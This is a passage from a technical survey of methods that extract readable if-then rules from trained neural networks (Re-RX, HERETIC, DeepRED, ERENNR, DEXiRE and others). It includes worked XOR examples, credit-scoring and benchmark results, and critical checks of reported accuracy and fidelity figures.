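### A network that the scores get wrong

The causal index fails on a very small network. This one computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

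h1 = σ(10x1 + 10x2 − 5)

h2 = σ(10x1 + 10x2 − 15)

y = σ(10h1 − 10h2 − 5)

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.007 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.992 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.992 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | no |

Unit h1 switches on when at least one input is 1, and h2 switches on only when both are. For each input, the weights multiply to 10 × 10 = 100 along one path and 10 × (−10) = −100 along the other, so both causal indices are 0. A method that selected inputs by these indices would give the rule learner neither one, even though changing either input always changes the class.

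One remedy is to add the absolute values of the products instead. Both inputs of the XOR network then score 200 and are kept. In the first example network the absolute scores are 48, 48, 64 and 8, so x4 still ranks last, but someone now has to choose the threshold below which an input is dropped.

Absolute sums have the opposite fault, because they stay high even when two paths really do cancel. If the bias of h2 alone changes from −15 to −5, the two hidden units become identical and their effects on the output cancel, so y is σ(−5), or about 0.007, for every case. Neither input matters any more, so the signed index of 0 is now correct, but the absolute sum for each input is still 200.

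These two networks have the same weights and differ in only one bias. Any score that uses the weights but ignores the biases will therefore give the inputs the same values in both networks, however it combines the path products, and will be wrong about one of the networks.

The calculus shows what the causal index leaves out. The rate at which the output changes with input i is

∂y/∂x(i) = y(1 − y) Σ w(i, j) v(j) h(j)(1 − h(j))

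The causal index is the same sum without the factors h(j)(1 − h(j)), which measure how sensitive each hidden unit is at that point. In the XOR network, h1 reacts when one input switches on and h2 reacts when the other switches on as well, because their biases differ. Their opposing effects therefore occur at different points, but the index adds them as if they occurred at the same point.

Even this derivative is an unreliable score for a single case. When x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the two hidden units are equally sensitive and the derivative is zero, although changing x1 to 0 would change the class.

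Testing the network from outside can avoid the problem. Flipping x1 changes the output in all four cases, and so does flipping x2. In 1993, Goh proposed two importance measures based on sensitivity analysis, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify as pedagogical. One of them covers an input's whole range and identifies peaks at critical values. However, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so a thorough outside test has to repeat the changes under many combinations, while a weight score needs only one pass through the network.

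### Re-RX: choosing inputs by pruning

Pruning removes connections that a trained network does not need. An input that loses all its connections is no longer part of the network, so pruning also selects the inputs.

Re-RX, short for "recursive rule extraction", uses the network's weights to choose which inputs the rule learner sees. Setiono, Baesens and Mues designed it for data with both discrete inputs, such as the purpose of a loan, and continuous ones, such as its size (*Recursive Neural Network Rule Extraction for Data With Mixed Attributes*, 2008). They tested it on credit scoring, where readable rules have a legal use because, as Hayashi points out, the United States Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to be able to explain why it refused an application.

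The procedure, as Hayashi sets it out, is:

1. Train a network on all the inputs and prune it.
2. Keep the inputs that are still in the network, and keep only the training cases that the pruned network classifies correctly.
3. If any discrete inputs remain, learn rules from those alone, using C4.5. If none remain, separate the classes with a hyperplane, which is a condition that compares a weighted sum of the continuous inputs with a constant, and stop.
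4. Check each rule's support (the share of cases it covers) and its error rate. If the support is above a threshold δ1 and the error rate is above a threshold δ2, take the cases the rule covers and run the whole procedure again on them, using only the discrete inputs that the rule does not mention. If there are none left, split the cases with a hyperplane instead.

Step 1 can use any method of training and pruning. Setiono's method adds a penalty during training for every nonzero weight. Many weights therefore end up close to zero, and removing the smallest usually does not harm accuracy.

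Pruning of this kind works for both of the small networks above because it takes the network's performance into account, while the path sums are calculated only from the weights. The XOR network has no small weights to remove, and fixing x1 at 0 would cut the accuracy from 100% to 50%. In the network with two identical hidden units, the penalty would push the useless weights towards zero.

The recursion keeps discrete and continuous inputs apart. Continuous inputs appear only in the lowest rules of the hierarchy, and only where the discrete ones were not good enough. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) defends this separation on grounds of readability. In one of its data sets, the status of a cheque account has only four possible values, whereas a threshold on the loan amount could fall anywhere, and a reader cannot tell why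 a competing method set it at 10,841.5.

Their rules for German credit data used only discrete inputs, with one exception. The rule for applicants with account balances from 0 to 200 was not accurate enough, so the algorithm recursively subdivided that group by the duration of the loan.

In this last step, a single hyperplane cannot separate the classes if the boundary between them in the continuous inputs is curved or interrupted, as it is for XOR, whatever the network has learned.

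After step 2, the network's answer matches the true answer in every remaining case, so C4.5 in effect learns from the true labels. The network determines which inputs and cases C4.5 receives, but the cases it misclassified are left out. Hayashi regards this as a benefit, since those cases may be outliers or have incorrect labels. But it means that Re-RX mainly aims at accuracy rather than fidelity, in Zhou's terms. Hayashi's comparisons include accuracy, the number of rules and their length, but not how often the rules agree with the network. It seems better to judge Re-RX as a way of building a readable classifier than as a way of finding out how a network behaves.

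### Results on credit data

Setiono and colleagues reported in 2008 that, on three real credit-scoring data sets, Re-RX produced more accurate and more comprehensible rules than other network rule-extraction methods. In *Rule extraction from minimal neural networks for credit card screening*, Setiono, Baesens and Mues (2011) made networks as small as possible before extracting rules from them. Both the small networks and their rules compared favourably in accuracy with other network-based classifiers, and the rules were concise.

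Hayashi tested the original algorithm and three variants on four data sets. Each variant changes one part of the procedure:

- Continuous Re-RX lets the decision tree use continuous inputs as well as discrete ones.
- Re-RX with J48graft replaces C4.5 with a related algorithm that "grafts" new branches onto a finished tree. The branches reclassify regions that contain no training cases or only misclassified ones, and they may not spoil any case that is already right.
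- Sampling Re-RX first trains several networks and discards training cases that too many of them get wrong. It then trains a new network on the rest and extracts rules from that.

The public German and Australian data sets contain 1,000 and 690 cases. Bene1 and Bene2, from financial institutions in the Benelux countries, contain 3,123 and 7,190. Hayashi used ten runs of tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The table gives the accuracy on test cases, with the average number of rules in brackets.

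| Data set | Re-RX | Sampling Re-RX | Re-RX with J48graft | Continuous Re-RX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.8% (45.1) | 73.2% (19.3) | 72.8% (16.7) | 75.2% (39.6) |
| Australian | 86.1% (15.4) | 86.5% (11.0) | 86.0% (4.6) | 86.9% (14.0) |
| Bene1 | 70.2% (43.2) | 72.1% (25.5) | 71.0% (27.7) | 72.5% (48.4) |
| Bene2 | 71.7% (54.4) | 72.6% (28.3) | 70.7% (27.6) | 74.7% (75.9) |

On the German data, the original Re-RX is only about two percentage points more accurate than a single rule that accepts everyone. That rule would be right about 70% of the time, because about 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks. Re-RX needs 45 rules, with over nine conditions each, for that gain.

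Hayashi also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, and is not distorted by the mix of good and bad risks. The four versions score between 0.65 and 0.69 on the German data and between 0.60 and 0.65 on Bene2, so the rules distinguish good risks from bad only somewhat better than guessing.

On the Australian data the area is about 0.86, but that problem seems too easy to show differences between the methods. One method in the comparison, which extracts rules from a support vector machine (another kind of classifier), averaged two rules with one condition each, equivalent to a single yes-or-no test, and classified 85.6% of cases correctly.

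Readability is a problem there too. One rule set that Hayashi prints for the Australian data has four rules using only three binary inputs, and can be shortened to "class 2 if D31, and either D28 or D32; otherwise class 1". The data's publishers replaced all the names with meaningless symbols to protect confidentiality, so no one can say what these rules mean for an applicant. Measures that count rules and conditions do not detect this problem.

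Continuous Re-RX was the most accurate version on all four data sets. Its lead over the original ranged from 0.9 percentage points on the Australian data to 3.4 on the German data. This suggests that strictly separating discrete and continuous inputs, the original algorithm's main appeal, reduces accuracy somewhat.

The comparison with other methods is mixed. On the German data, Minerva, which can describe many kinds of model, was right 70.5% of the time with only 8.4 rules. A method based on support vector machines matched Continuous Re-RX with 75.1%, but used 85.4 rules. The figures for these competitors come from earlier publications, so small differences in accuracy may not mean much. The differences in rule count are harder to dismiss, and Hayashi calls Re-RX's tendency to produce too many rules its most serious problem. This casts some doubt on the 2008 claim of greater comprehensibility,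 at least for the original version.

### How much the J48graft variant helps

The evidence for Re-RX with J48graft differs greatly between experiments. In *Recursive-Rule Extraction Algorithm with J48graft and Applications to Generating Credit Scores*, Hayashi, Tanaka and colleagues (2016) compared it with the original Re-RX on some of the same data, averaging over ten runs.

| Data set | Original, Hayashi and colleagues | J48graft, Hayashi and colleagues | Gain | Gain in Hayashi's larger comparison |
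|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.7% | 80.5% | 8.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Bene1 | 71.4% | 74.2% | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Bene2 | 72.2% | 75.5% | 3.3 points | −1.0 point |

Both papers appeared in 2016. The larger comparison used cross-validation, while Hayashi and colleagues describe fixed proportions of training and test cases, such as 70% and 30% for the German data. That might explain part of the difference, but a gap of almost eight points is large for the same algorithm on the same data. The cross-validated figures seem safer to rely on because every case is tested in each run.

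The number of rules fell more consistently. On the German data, the average fell from 24.9 to 14.4 in one experiment and from 45.1 to 16.7 in the other. It also fell on Bene1 and Bene2 in both experiments. Hayashi and colleagues found smaller reductions on three versions of a credit card data set, where the original produced only six to nine rules.

Grafting leads to fewer rules, which is a little surprising because it makes each tree more complex. One possible explanation is that Re-RX starts again to subdivide any rule that is too inaccurate. If grafting makes the first rules more accurate, fewer of them need subdividing.

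Hayashi's *Use of a Deep Belief Network for Small High-Level Abstraction Data Sets* describes a separate variant that trains a deep belief network one layer at a time, then transfers its weights to the network that Re-RX prunes. Hayashi applied the method to three small medical data sets, on breast cancer, mammograms and skin disease.

Training Re-RX with J48graft on the 1,000 German cases took about five seconds on a workstation in 2016, but Hayashi considered data sets of 88,789 and 138,606 cases too large to process in a reasonable time.

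### What the network adds to the tree

These credit results don't show whether the network was worth training, because Hayashi's tables don't include an ordinary decision tree grown directly from the data. The 2024 comparison from Meiji University does include one, testing J48graft both on its own and as part of Re-RX. It uses ten public data sets, again with ten runs of tenfold cross-validation.

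It also includes RuleCOSI+, which condenses an ensemble of trees into a short list of rules. The researchers tuned every method automatically to balance good classification with few rules.

This table shows their results, averaged over the ten data sets. The F1 score combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true "yes" cases that the rules find). A perfect score is 100.

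| Method | Average F1 score | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 70.7 | 1.5 |
| J48graft alone | 70.3 | 4.3 |
| Re-RX with J48graft | 67.8 | 2.2 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 73.9 | 1.5 |

Adding the network made J48graft's rules about half as long on average and slightly less accurate. Re-RX with J48graft had a higher F1 score than J48graft alone on three of the ten data sets and shorter rules on nine. Most of the difference in length comes from two data sets, on chemical biodegradability and spam e-mail, where J48graft alone produced very long rules. The ordinary decision tree, which uses no network, did better than Re-RX on both average F1 score and average rule length.

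The researchers argue that counting rules and conditions is unfair to Re-RX. RuleCOSI+ produces a decision list, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so a reader who wants to understand the third rule also has to work through the first two. They propose a measure called CREP, which estimates how many conditions a reader must check for a typical case:

CREP = Σ (number of conditions in rule r) × (share of training cases that r covers)

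For a decision list, the conditions of the earlier rules also count. The C4.5 tree for the first example network has four leaves, with 1, 2, 3 and 3 conditions, for a plain average of 2.25. But half the cases reach the first leaf, a quarter reach the second, and an eighth reach each of the others, so CREP is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75. This seems a fairer measure, since most readers will see the common rules far more often than the rare ones. By CREP, Re-RX with J48graft and the ordinary decision tree both did better than the other methods, including RuleCOSI+.

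Short rules can still miss many cases. On data about a bank's marketing campaign, the example rule set from Re-RX used only discrete inputs and was easy to read. But on average the algorithm found only 18% of the true "yes" cases, compared with 29% for J48graft alone, 31% for the decision tree and 49% for RuleCOSI+.

These results do not isolate the effect of choosing inputs with a network. Re-RX with J48graft also keeps numerical inputs out of its first tree, and the gains from Continuous Re-RX suggest that this may account for much of the lost accuracy. A cleaner test would run the same tree algorithm twice, once with all the inputs and once with only the surviving ones, both discrete and continuous.

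## Learning rules for each hidden unit and joining them

DEDEC and Re-RX use a network to choose the inputs and cases given to the rule learner, and don't use the hidden units after that. HERETIC, FERNN, DeepRED and several related methods apply the rule learner to the hidden units. Each unit computes something much simpler than the whole network, so a small tree can often describe it well. Combining the separate descriptions into one set of rules about the inputs is the difficult step.

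### HERETIC step by step

HERETIC, short for "Hierarchical and Eclectic Rule Extraction via Tree Induction and Combination", accepts feedforward networks with any number of hidden layers. Al Iqbal sets out these steps:

1. Train the network with a steep logistic function, σ(mz), where m is about 100 or more. Almost every activation then lies very close to 0 or 1.
2. Run the training cases through the network and record the output of every unit as 0 or 1.
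3. For each hidden and output unit, grow a C4.5 tree that predicts the unit's output from the outputs of the layer below. The trees do not depend on each other, so a computer can grow them in parallel.
4. Rewrite each tree in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of conjunctions joined by "or".
5. Starting from the output unit, replace each hidden unit with its rules until only inputs remain.
6. Simplify the result with Espresso, a program for minimising logic circuits.

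The derivative of the steep function contains the factor m, which makes the training steps larger. Al Iqbal compensated with a learning rate of 0.002, which is equivalent to an ordinary rate of 0.2 at m = 100.

To try this on the example network, keep its weights and multiply each unit's sum by 100. The activations are then 0 or 1 for all practical purposes, and C4.5 finds these rules:

| Unit | Rules for 1 | Rules for 0 |
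|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 and x2 | not x1, or (x1 and not x2) |
| h2 | x3 | not x3 |
| y | h2, or (not h2 and h1) | not h2 and not h1 |

Substitution gives "yes if x3, or (not x3 and x1 and x2)". This contains the same unnecessary "not x3" as the tree that C4.5 grew from the network's answers alone. Espresso removes it, so the final rule is "(x1 and x2) or x3", which is exactly the function the network computes.

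The steep function is important because rounding the activations of ordinary logistic units can cause errors. The version of the network on which SUBSET failed has an ordinary logistic function and an output threshold of 7.8. When its activations are rounded to 0 or 1, two cases have h1 on and h2 off, and the network classifies one as "yes" and the other as "no". Six cases have h1 off and h2 on, of which five are "yes" and one is "no". Any rules based on the rounded activations must therefore get at least two of the 16 cases wrong. Training with a steep function avoids this, but someone has to train the network with HERETIC in mind. Al Iqbal notes that HERETIC can also start from an existing network, but the rounding errors return if that network has ordinary logistic units.

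Al Iqbal's illustration of substitution contains a mistake. It has a hidden unit X with these rules:

- X = 1 if (A = 1 and B = 0) or (A = 0 and C = 1)
- X = 0 if (A = 0 and B = 0) or (A = 1 and C = 0)

If A and B are 0 and C is 1, both rules apply. For two of the eight combinations of A, B and C, the rules make X both 1 and 0, and for two others they give it no value. After substitution, rules for opposite classes can apply to the same case. The fault is in the illustration, not the algorithm, because a real decision tree sends every case down exactly one path to one leaf and so can't produce such rules.

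### What the stated cost leaves out

Al Iqbal takes the time C4.5 needs for n cases and k features to be proportional to nk². The features for a unit are the outputs of the layer below, so growing all the trees takes

O(n·h²·u)

where u is the number of units and h is the size of the widest layer. With 1,000 cases, 40 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, this comes to about 130 million steps. SUBSET could face 2^40, or about a trillion, sets of connections for a single unit. Avoiding that search is a real advantage.

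But the formula treats substitution as if it cost nothing, and Al Iqbal counts the work of simplification as quadratic in the number of inputs, however many rules there are to simplify. Suppose that the rules for each state of a unit consist of r conjunctions with k conditions each. Every condition in a conjunction refers to a unit below, which has its own r alternatives, and the expanded rules have to list every way of combining them. If T(d) is the number of conjunctions after joining d levels, then

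T(d) = r · T(d − 1)^k, with T(1) = r

For k = 1 this gives r^d, which is exponential in depth. For larger k it gives r^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1)), where the exponent also grows exponentially with depth.

Nested exclusive-or shows the effect. The first level compares inputs in pairs, the next compares the results in pairs, and so on. Each comparison needs two conjunctions of two conditions, so r = k = 2. (In a network, each level takes up two layers, because one unit cannot compute XOR.)

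| Levels | Inputs | Conditions if the rules stay separate | Conjunctions after substitution | Conditions after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 16 | 60 | 32,768 | 524,288 |

Espresso can't shorten these rules because changing any one input always changes the class, so every conjunction has to mention every input. The growth therefore affects any method limited to ordinary if-then rules about the inputs, not only HERETIC. Most functions are easier to simplify than XOR, and their rules may shrink a great deal, but the computer may first have to build the long version.

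### The HERETIC experiment

Al Iqbal compared HERETIC with TREPAN, FERNN and C4.5 on seven benchmark problems. The networks had one or two hidden layers and a total of 6 to 20 hidden units, so substitution was unlikely to produce an unmanageable number of rules. The three Monks problems are artificial puzzles with 432 possible cases, and come with their own training and test sets. Al Iqbal used tenfold cross-validation for the other four, ran everything 20 times and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

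| Problem | Network | HERETIC | TREPAN | FERNN | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 94.83 | 94.75 | 85.42 | 91.72 | 85.64 |
| Breast cancer | 95.57 | 95.87 | 91.23 | 95.81 | 88.78 |
| Heart disease | 87.83 | 85.33 | 78.42 | 82.23 | 79.64 |
| Voting | 96.35 | 96.54 | 90.19 | 94.70 | 93.42 |
| Monks 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.34 | 97.50 | 100.0 |
| Monks 2 | 98.84 | 97.45 | 87.94 | 94.95 | 75.34 |
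| Monks 3 | 100 | 99.43 | 95.39 | 98.98 | 98.98 |

Of the three extraction methods, HERETIC produced the most accurate rules on every problem. Their accuracy differed significantly from the network's only on heart disease and Monks 2. HERETIC's lead over C4.5 was largest on Monks 2, where the answer is "yes" when exactly two of six features have their first value. A network can count these features with a weighted sum, but an ordinary tree needs separate paths for many combinations.

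TREPAN's figures are surprisingly poor. Its M-of-N tests should suit Monks 2, since the rule "at least 2 of 6 but not at least 3 of 6" takes only two tests. TREPAN also beat C4.5 on promoters, heart disease and voting in Craven's experiments, but here it did worse than C4.5 on all three. The data and settings may have differed, but Al Iqbal's conclusion that learning one tree from a whole network brings "few real performance gains" seems too strong.

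The fidelity figures have a more serious problem. HERETIC's range from 98.35% to 100%, higher than TREPAN's on every problem and higher than FERNN's on all but Monks 3. But if accuracy and fidelity refer to the same cases, the rules' accuracy cannot differ from the network's by more than one minus the fidelity. Eight of the 21 results break this limit:

| Method | Problem | Difference from network's accuracy (points) | 1 − fidelity (points) |
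|---|---|---|---|
| HERETIC | Heart disease | 2.50 | 0.90 |
| HERETIC | Monks 2 | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| TREPAN | Promoters | 9.41 | 5.78 |
| TREPAN | Voting | 6.16 | 4.91 |
| TREPAN | Monks 1 | 1.66 | 0.66 |
| TREPAN | Monks 2 | 10.90 | 8.54 |
| FERNN | Monks 1 | 2.50 | 1.55 |
| FERNN | Monks 3 | 1.02 | 0.41 |

Averaging can't explain this, because a limit that holds in every run also holds for the averages. Al Iqbal doesn't specify which cases were used for each measure, but may have measured accuracy on test cases and fidelity on training cases. If so, the fidelity figures partly reflect how well each method fitted cases it had already seen, and we can't use them to determine which method best reproduces the network on new ones.

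The accuracy table also has flaws. It lists a standard deviation of 0.672 for the network's 100.0% on Monks 1, although scores that average 100% cannot vary. FERNN requires a network with one hidden layer, but the networks for breast cancer and heart disease had two, so FERNN's rules for those datasets presumably describe different networks. Al Iqbal reports no rule counts or lengths, so no numbers support the claim that Espresso makes the rules compact.

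The experiment is reasonable evidence that HERETIC loses little accuracy on small networks, but much weaker evidence about how it ranks against TREPAN and FERNN.

### Other ways to describe a hidden layer

FERNN, or "Fast Extraction of Rules from Neural Networks", works backwards from the output of a network with one hidden layer. It first builds a decision tree, using information gain to choose the relevant hidden units and split each one's activation into two ranges. It then keeps only the inputs with large weights into those units and writes rules that distinguish the two ranges. FERNN is faster than ordinary pruning because it doesn't retrain the network. In its inventors' tests, its trees were about as accurate and as large as those from a method that prunes and retrains.

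In the original example network, FERNN would cut both activations at about 0.5 and could safely drop x4, whose weights are only 0.5 and −0.5. With the output threshold at 7.8, dropping x4 would be a mistake, because even a small weight can matter when a unit's sum is close to the point where the class changes. If x1 and x2 are 1 and x3 is 0, the network's answer is "no" when x4 is 0 and "yes" when x4 is 1.

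In *A clustering genetic algorithm for extracting rules from multilayer perceptions*, Hruschka and Ebecken group hidden activations into clusters instead of cutting them in two. They search for the clusters with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate groupings and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. They then write rules that describe each cluster in terms of the inputs. Hailesilassie notes that the method builds on RX and is for shallow networks. Hruschka and Ebecken demonstrated it on the Iris data (measurements of three kinds of flower) and on weather data, and later tested it on four benchmark data sets.

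Clusters can capture intermediate activations that an on-or-off description loses. But a clustering algorithm that ignores the classes may separate activations that have the same effect on the output. In the example network, the activations of h1 fall into three groups, near 0, 0.05 and 0.95, and the first two have the same effect. C4.5 uses the classes to choose its cuts, so it would only separate the third group from the other two.

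### ERENNR: replacing hidden units with ranges

Chakraborty, Biswas and Purkayastha (2018), in *Rule Extraction from Neural Network Using Input Data Ranges Recursively*, designed ERENNR to use neither weights nor decision trees. They argue that rules from weights depend too much on the network's structure and that decision trees produce larger rules. ERENNR prunes the inputs and retrains the network on the cases it already classifies correctly, using a steep function that makes every hidden unit either +1 or −1. For each state of each hidden unit, it records the lowest and highest value of every input. If pruning has removed x4, the example network gives:

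| State | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| h1 = −1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| h2 = +1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| h2 = −1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |

ERENNR next lists the combinations of hidden states that occur in each class and discards any that occur in more than one class. It turns each remaining combination into a rule by taking, for every input, the lowest minimum and the highest maximum among the states involved.

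This last step is odd because it makes every rule cover every case. The combination h1 = +1 and h2 = −1 means that x1 and x2 are 1 and x3 is 0, which is where the ranges overlap. Taking the lowest minimum and highest maximum instead gives a range of 0 to 1 for every input. The same happens with the other three combinations, so the four rules are identical even though they belong to two different classes.

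The worked example on the Australian credit data shows similar losses. The network had 25 hidden units and 124 useful combinations of their states, but only two rules were left after ERENNR removed the redundant and useless ones. After pruning, the second rule was "if attribute 8 is at most 1, then class 0". Attribute 8 is always 0 or 1, so every applicant meets this condition. ERENNR then shortens the rules where this improves accuracy, and subdivides inaccurate rules recursively, as Re-RX does. These later steps produced eight rules with a test accuracy of 85.99%, and probably account for much of that accuracy.

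In tenfold cross-validation on 11 data sets, ERENNR was more accurate than Re-RX and RxREN (a pedagogical method that also writes rules as input ranges) on all 11, and more accurate than an ordinary decision tree on nine. Some of these results mean little, however, because the rules missed nearly all the positive cases. On a single split into 70% training and 30% test cases, the rules for blood donors found one of the 56 positive cases (1.79%). Their accuracy was 75.56%, compared with 75.11% for answering "no" for everyone. The rules also found fewer than 2% of the positive cases on the eye and census data.

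The problem with HERETIC's figures recurs in the thyroid result. On the same split, the network classified 90.51% of test cases correctly and the rules 95.31%. These accuracies differ by 4.80 points, but with the reported fidelity of 97.27% they could differ by at most 2.73. The network was also less accurate than a rule that classifies every patient as normal, since 92.6% of the patients are in the normal group.

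Chakraborty, Biswas and Purkayastha (2020) extended the approach to several hidden layers with ERENN-MHL, a method described in *Rule extraction from neural network trained using deep belief network*. It extracts knowledge from each layer separately, treating the first hidden layer differently from the rest, then combines and refines the results. They report higher accuracy than some existing extraction methods.

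### From CRED to DeepRED

CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001, grows a C4.5 tree that predicts the output from the exact hidden activations. For every condition in that tree, such as "h2 > 0.5", it grows another tree that predicts from the inputs whether the condition holds. It then replaces the hidden-unit conditions with the input conditions from these trees. HERETIC grows one tree for every unit, whereas CRED may grow several for one unit and none for another. Using exact activations also lets CRED handle the example network with the threshold of 7.8, where four cuts, two on each hidden unit, are enough to classify all 16 cases correctly.

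CRED works only with a single hidden layer, but *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended it to any number. DeepRED works back from the last hidden layer to the inputs, growing a tree for each distinct condition in the rules for the layer above. It then joins the rules one layer at a time. After each step it deletes redundant conditions and impossible rules, such as one that requires an input to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2. These deletions save a lot of time and memory.

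XOR shows what DeepRED can gain from a network's structure. With four inputs, these four cases can be enough to recover the whole function:

| x1, x2, x3, x4 | x1 XOR x2 | x3 XOR x4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first pair of inputs takes all four possible combinations of values, as do the second pair and the two intermediate results. Each local tree is therefore trained on every combination of its own inputs, although the table contains only four of the 16 possible cases. Inputs and classes alone give a learner no basis for dividing the problem this way.

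Zilke and colleagues tested this on a network they built by hand for the XOR of eight inputs. Given 150 of the 256 possible cases, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network perfectly. Their pedagogical baseline, C4.5 trained on the network's answers to the same cases, never did better than guessing. But they had designed the network to split the problem into small pieces, and a trained network might not split it as neatly. The perfect rules also had 1,024 conditions, the same number as in the table of nested XOR above.

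Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on networks trained on two artificial problems. One problem involved comparisons between continuous inputs, such as "x3 is greater than x4 and x4 is greater than x5", which are hard for a tree to express. DeepRED's best rules for it were shorter and more faithful than the baseline's. The other was easier for a tree, and the baseline did much better. More training data often lowered DeepRED's fidelity, which they could not explain.

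DeepRED often failed to finish. Zilke and colleagues allowed each run 24 hours and about 10 gigabytes of memory.

| Problem | Units per layer | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, harder for trees | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Artificial, easier for trees | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Letters | 16-40-30-26 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | 784-10-5-2 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
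| XOR | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 141 runs, 65 failed, 54 of them because they ran out of memory. Most of the memory failures happened while DeepRED was joining rules, a step that HERETIC's complexity formula omits. The failures include 24 on a network with only five inputs and 15 hidden units, so runs can fail even on small networks.

DeepRED could not process the digits network until unimportant inputs were removed. On the problems with unimportant inputs, removing them beforehand made the rules much shorter with no clear loss of fidelity. Even so, *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) describes DeepRED as too computationally demanding for tasks with many inputs, such as image classification.

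### DEXiRE: fewer states and fewer rules

Contreras, Marini and colleagues (2022), in *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization*, try to limit the growth from the start. DEXiRE makes the hidden activations binary, as HERETIC does, finds which units are typically active for each class, and learns Boolean rules only between those units. Fewer conditions then need rules of their own. It also drops rules that cover few training cases and removes contradictions using satisfiability algorithms, which test whether a set of conditions can all be true at once.

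Contreras and colleagues compared DEXiRE with ECLAIRE, which learns from whole layers, on six data sets. Accuracy and fidelity were similar, and DEXiRE's rules had up to 74% fewer terms than ECLAIRE's. They also report that DEXiRE improved execution time by up to 197%, which presumably means a gain in speed, since time can't fall by more than 100%.

DEXiRE makes growth in the number of rules less likely but does not rule it out. Faithful rules for the XOR of eight inputs would still need 128 conjunctions, each covering only one of the 256 possible cases. Dropping rules with low coverage would shorten the list but give wrong answers for the cases those rules covered.

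### Leaving the rules separate

The most direct way to avoid the growth is to skip the substitution. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, grow trees much as DeepRED does, using C5.0, the successor to C4.5, but keep the conditions on hidden units as statements in a logic program. The program is written in answer set programming, a language in which a solver works out which statements follow from a set of rules and facts. Given the input values, the solver derives the states of the first hidden layer, then the next, and finally the class.

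They illustrate this with a small XOR network that has two hidden layers, with four units and two. The program has six rules and uses only one unit from each layer:

- The class is 0 if the second-layer unit is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise.
- That unit is at most −0.372 if the first-layer unit is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
- The first-layer unit is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 if both are 1.

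(Each of the first three lines stands for two rules.) Trieu and Son say that the program grows in proportion to the network. That is plausible for a fixed set of N training cases. A unit can have at most N − 1 useful cut points, and each cut point needs a tree with at most N leaves, so adding a unit adds a limited number of rules, and the number of rules does not multiply from one layer to the next.

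The resulting rules are harder to read, because a condition such as "the first-layer unit is above 0.746" means nothing until the reader traces it back to the inputs. Trieu and Son accept that a large program may be hard to inspect and suggest using it to analyse the network instead.

They tested the system on two artificial problems, each with ten inputs between 0 and 1. In one, the class is the XOR of the first two inputs after rounding. In the other, the class also depends on the third input. The figures are percentage accuracies, with ranges across several network designs.

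| Problem | Networks | Logic programs | Ordinary decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs | 95.1 to 96.3 | 92.6 to 94.0 | 84.4 |
| XOR of three inputs | 90.3 to 92.3 | 80.7 to 83.4 | 52.3 |

The programs were much more accurate than the trees, but on the harder problem they were 8 to 10 points less accurate than the networks. The networks for the two-input problem had only one hidden layer, so those results provide little evidence about the growth that the method is meant to avoid.

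Trieu and Son define fidelity as the ratio of the program's accuracy to the network's. This can be misleading, because two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time have a fidelity of 100% but could disagree on up to 20% of cases.

They also used the program to find hidden units that matter little. They scored each unit by multiplying the number of rules that lead to it by the number that depend on it, and a few units accounted for most of the total. On the three-input problem, a network with 10 hidden units was then about as accurate as one with 128 (92.1% compared with 91.9%). The program extracted from the smaller network was 82.8% accurate, compared with 83.4% for the larger one.

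## Learning rules from whole layers of a deep network

HERETIC and DeepRED describe hidden units one at a time and then combine the descriptions, which can produce a very large number of rules. ECLAIRE and several later methods treat all the activations of a hidden layer as one set of features. They relate these activations to the network's output, then relate the inputs directly to the patterns found in that layer, skipping the layers in between.

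### REM-D, the predecessor

*REM* by Shams, Dimanov and colleagues introduces REM-D, built to explain networks that predict types of breast cancer from gene activity. REM-D works backwards from the output to the inputs, as DeepRED does, but needs less time and memory. It uses C5.0 instead of C4.5, merges the rules from each layer as soon as it extracts them, and grows further trees only for the conditions that remain after the merge.

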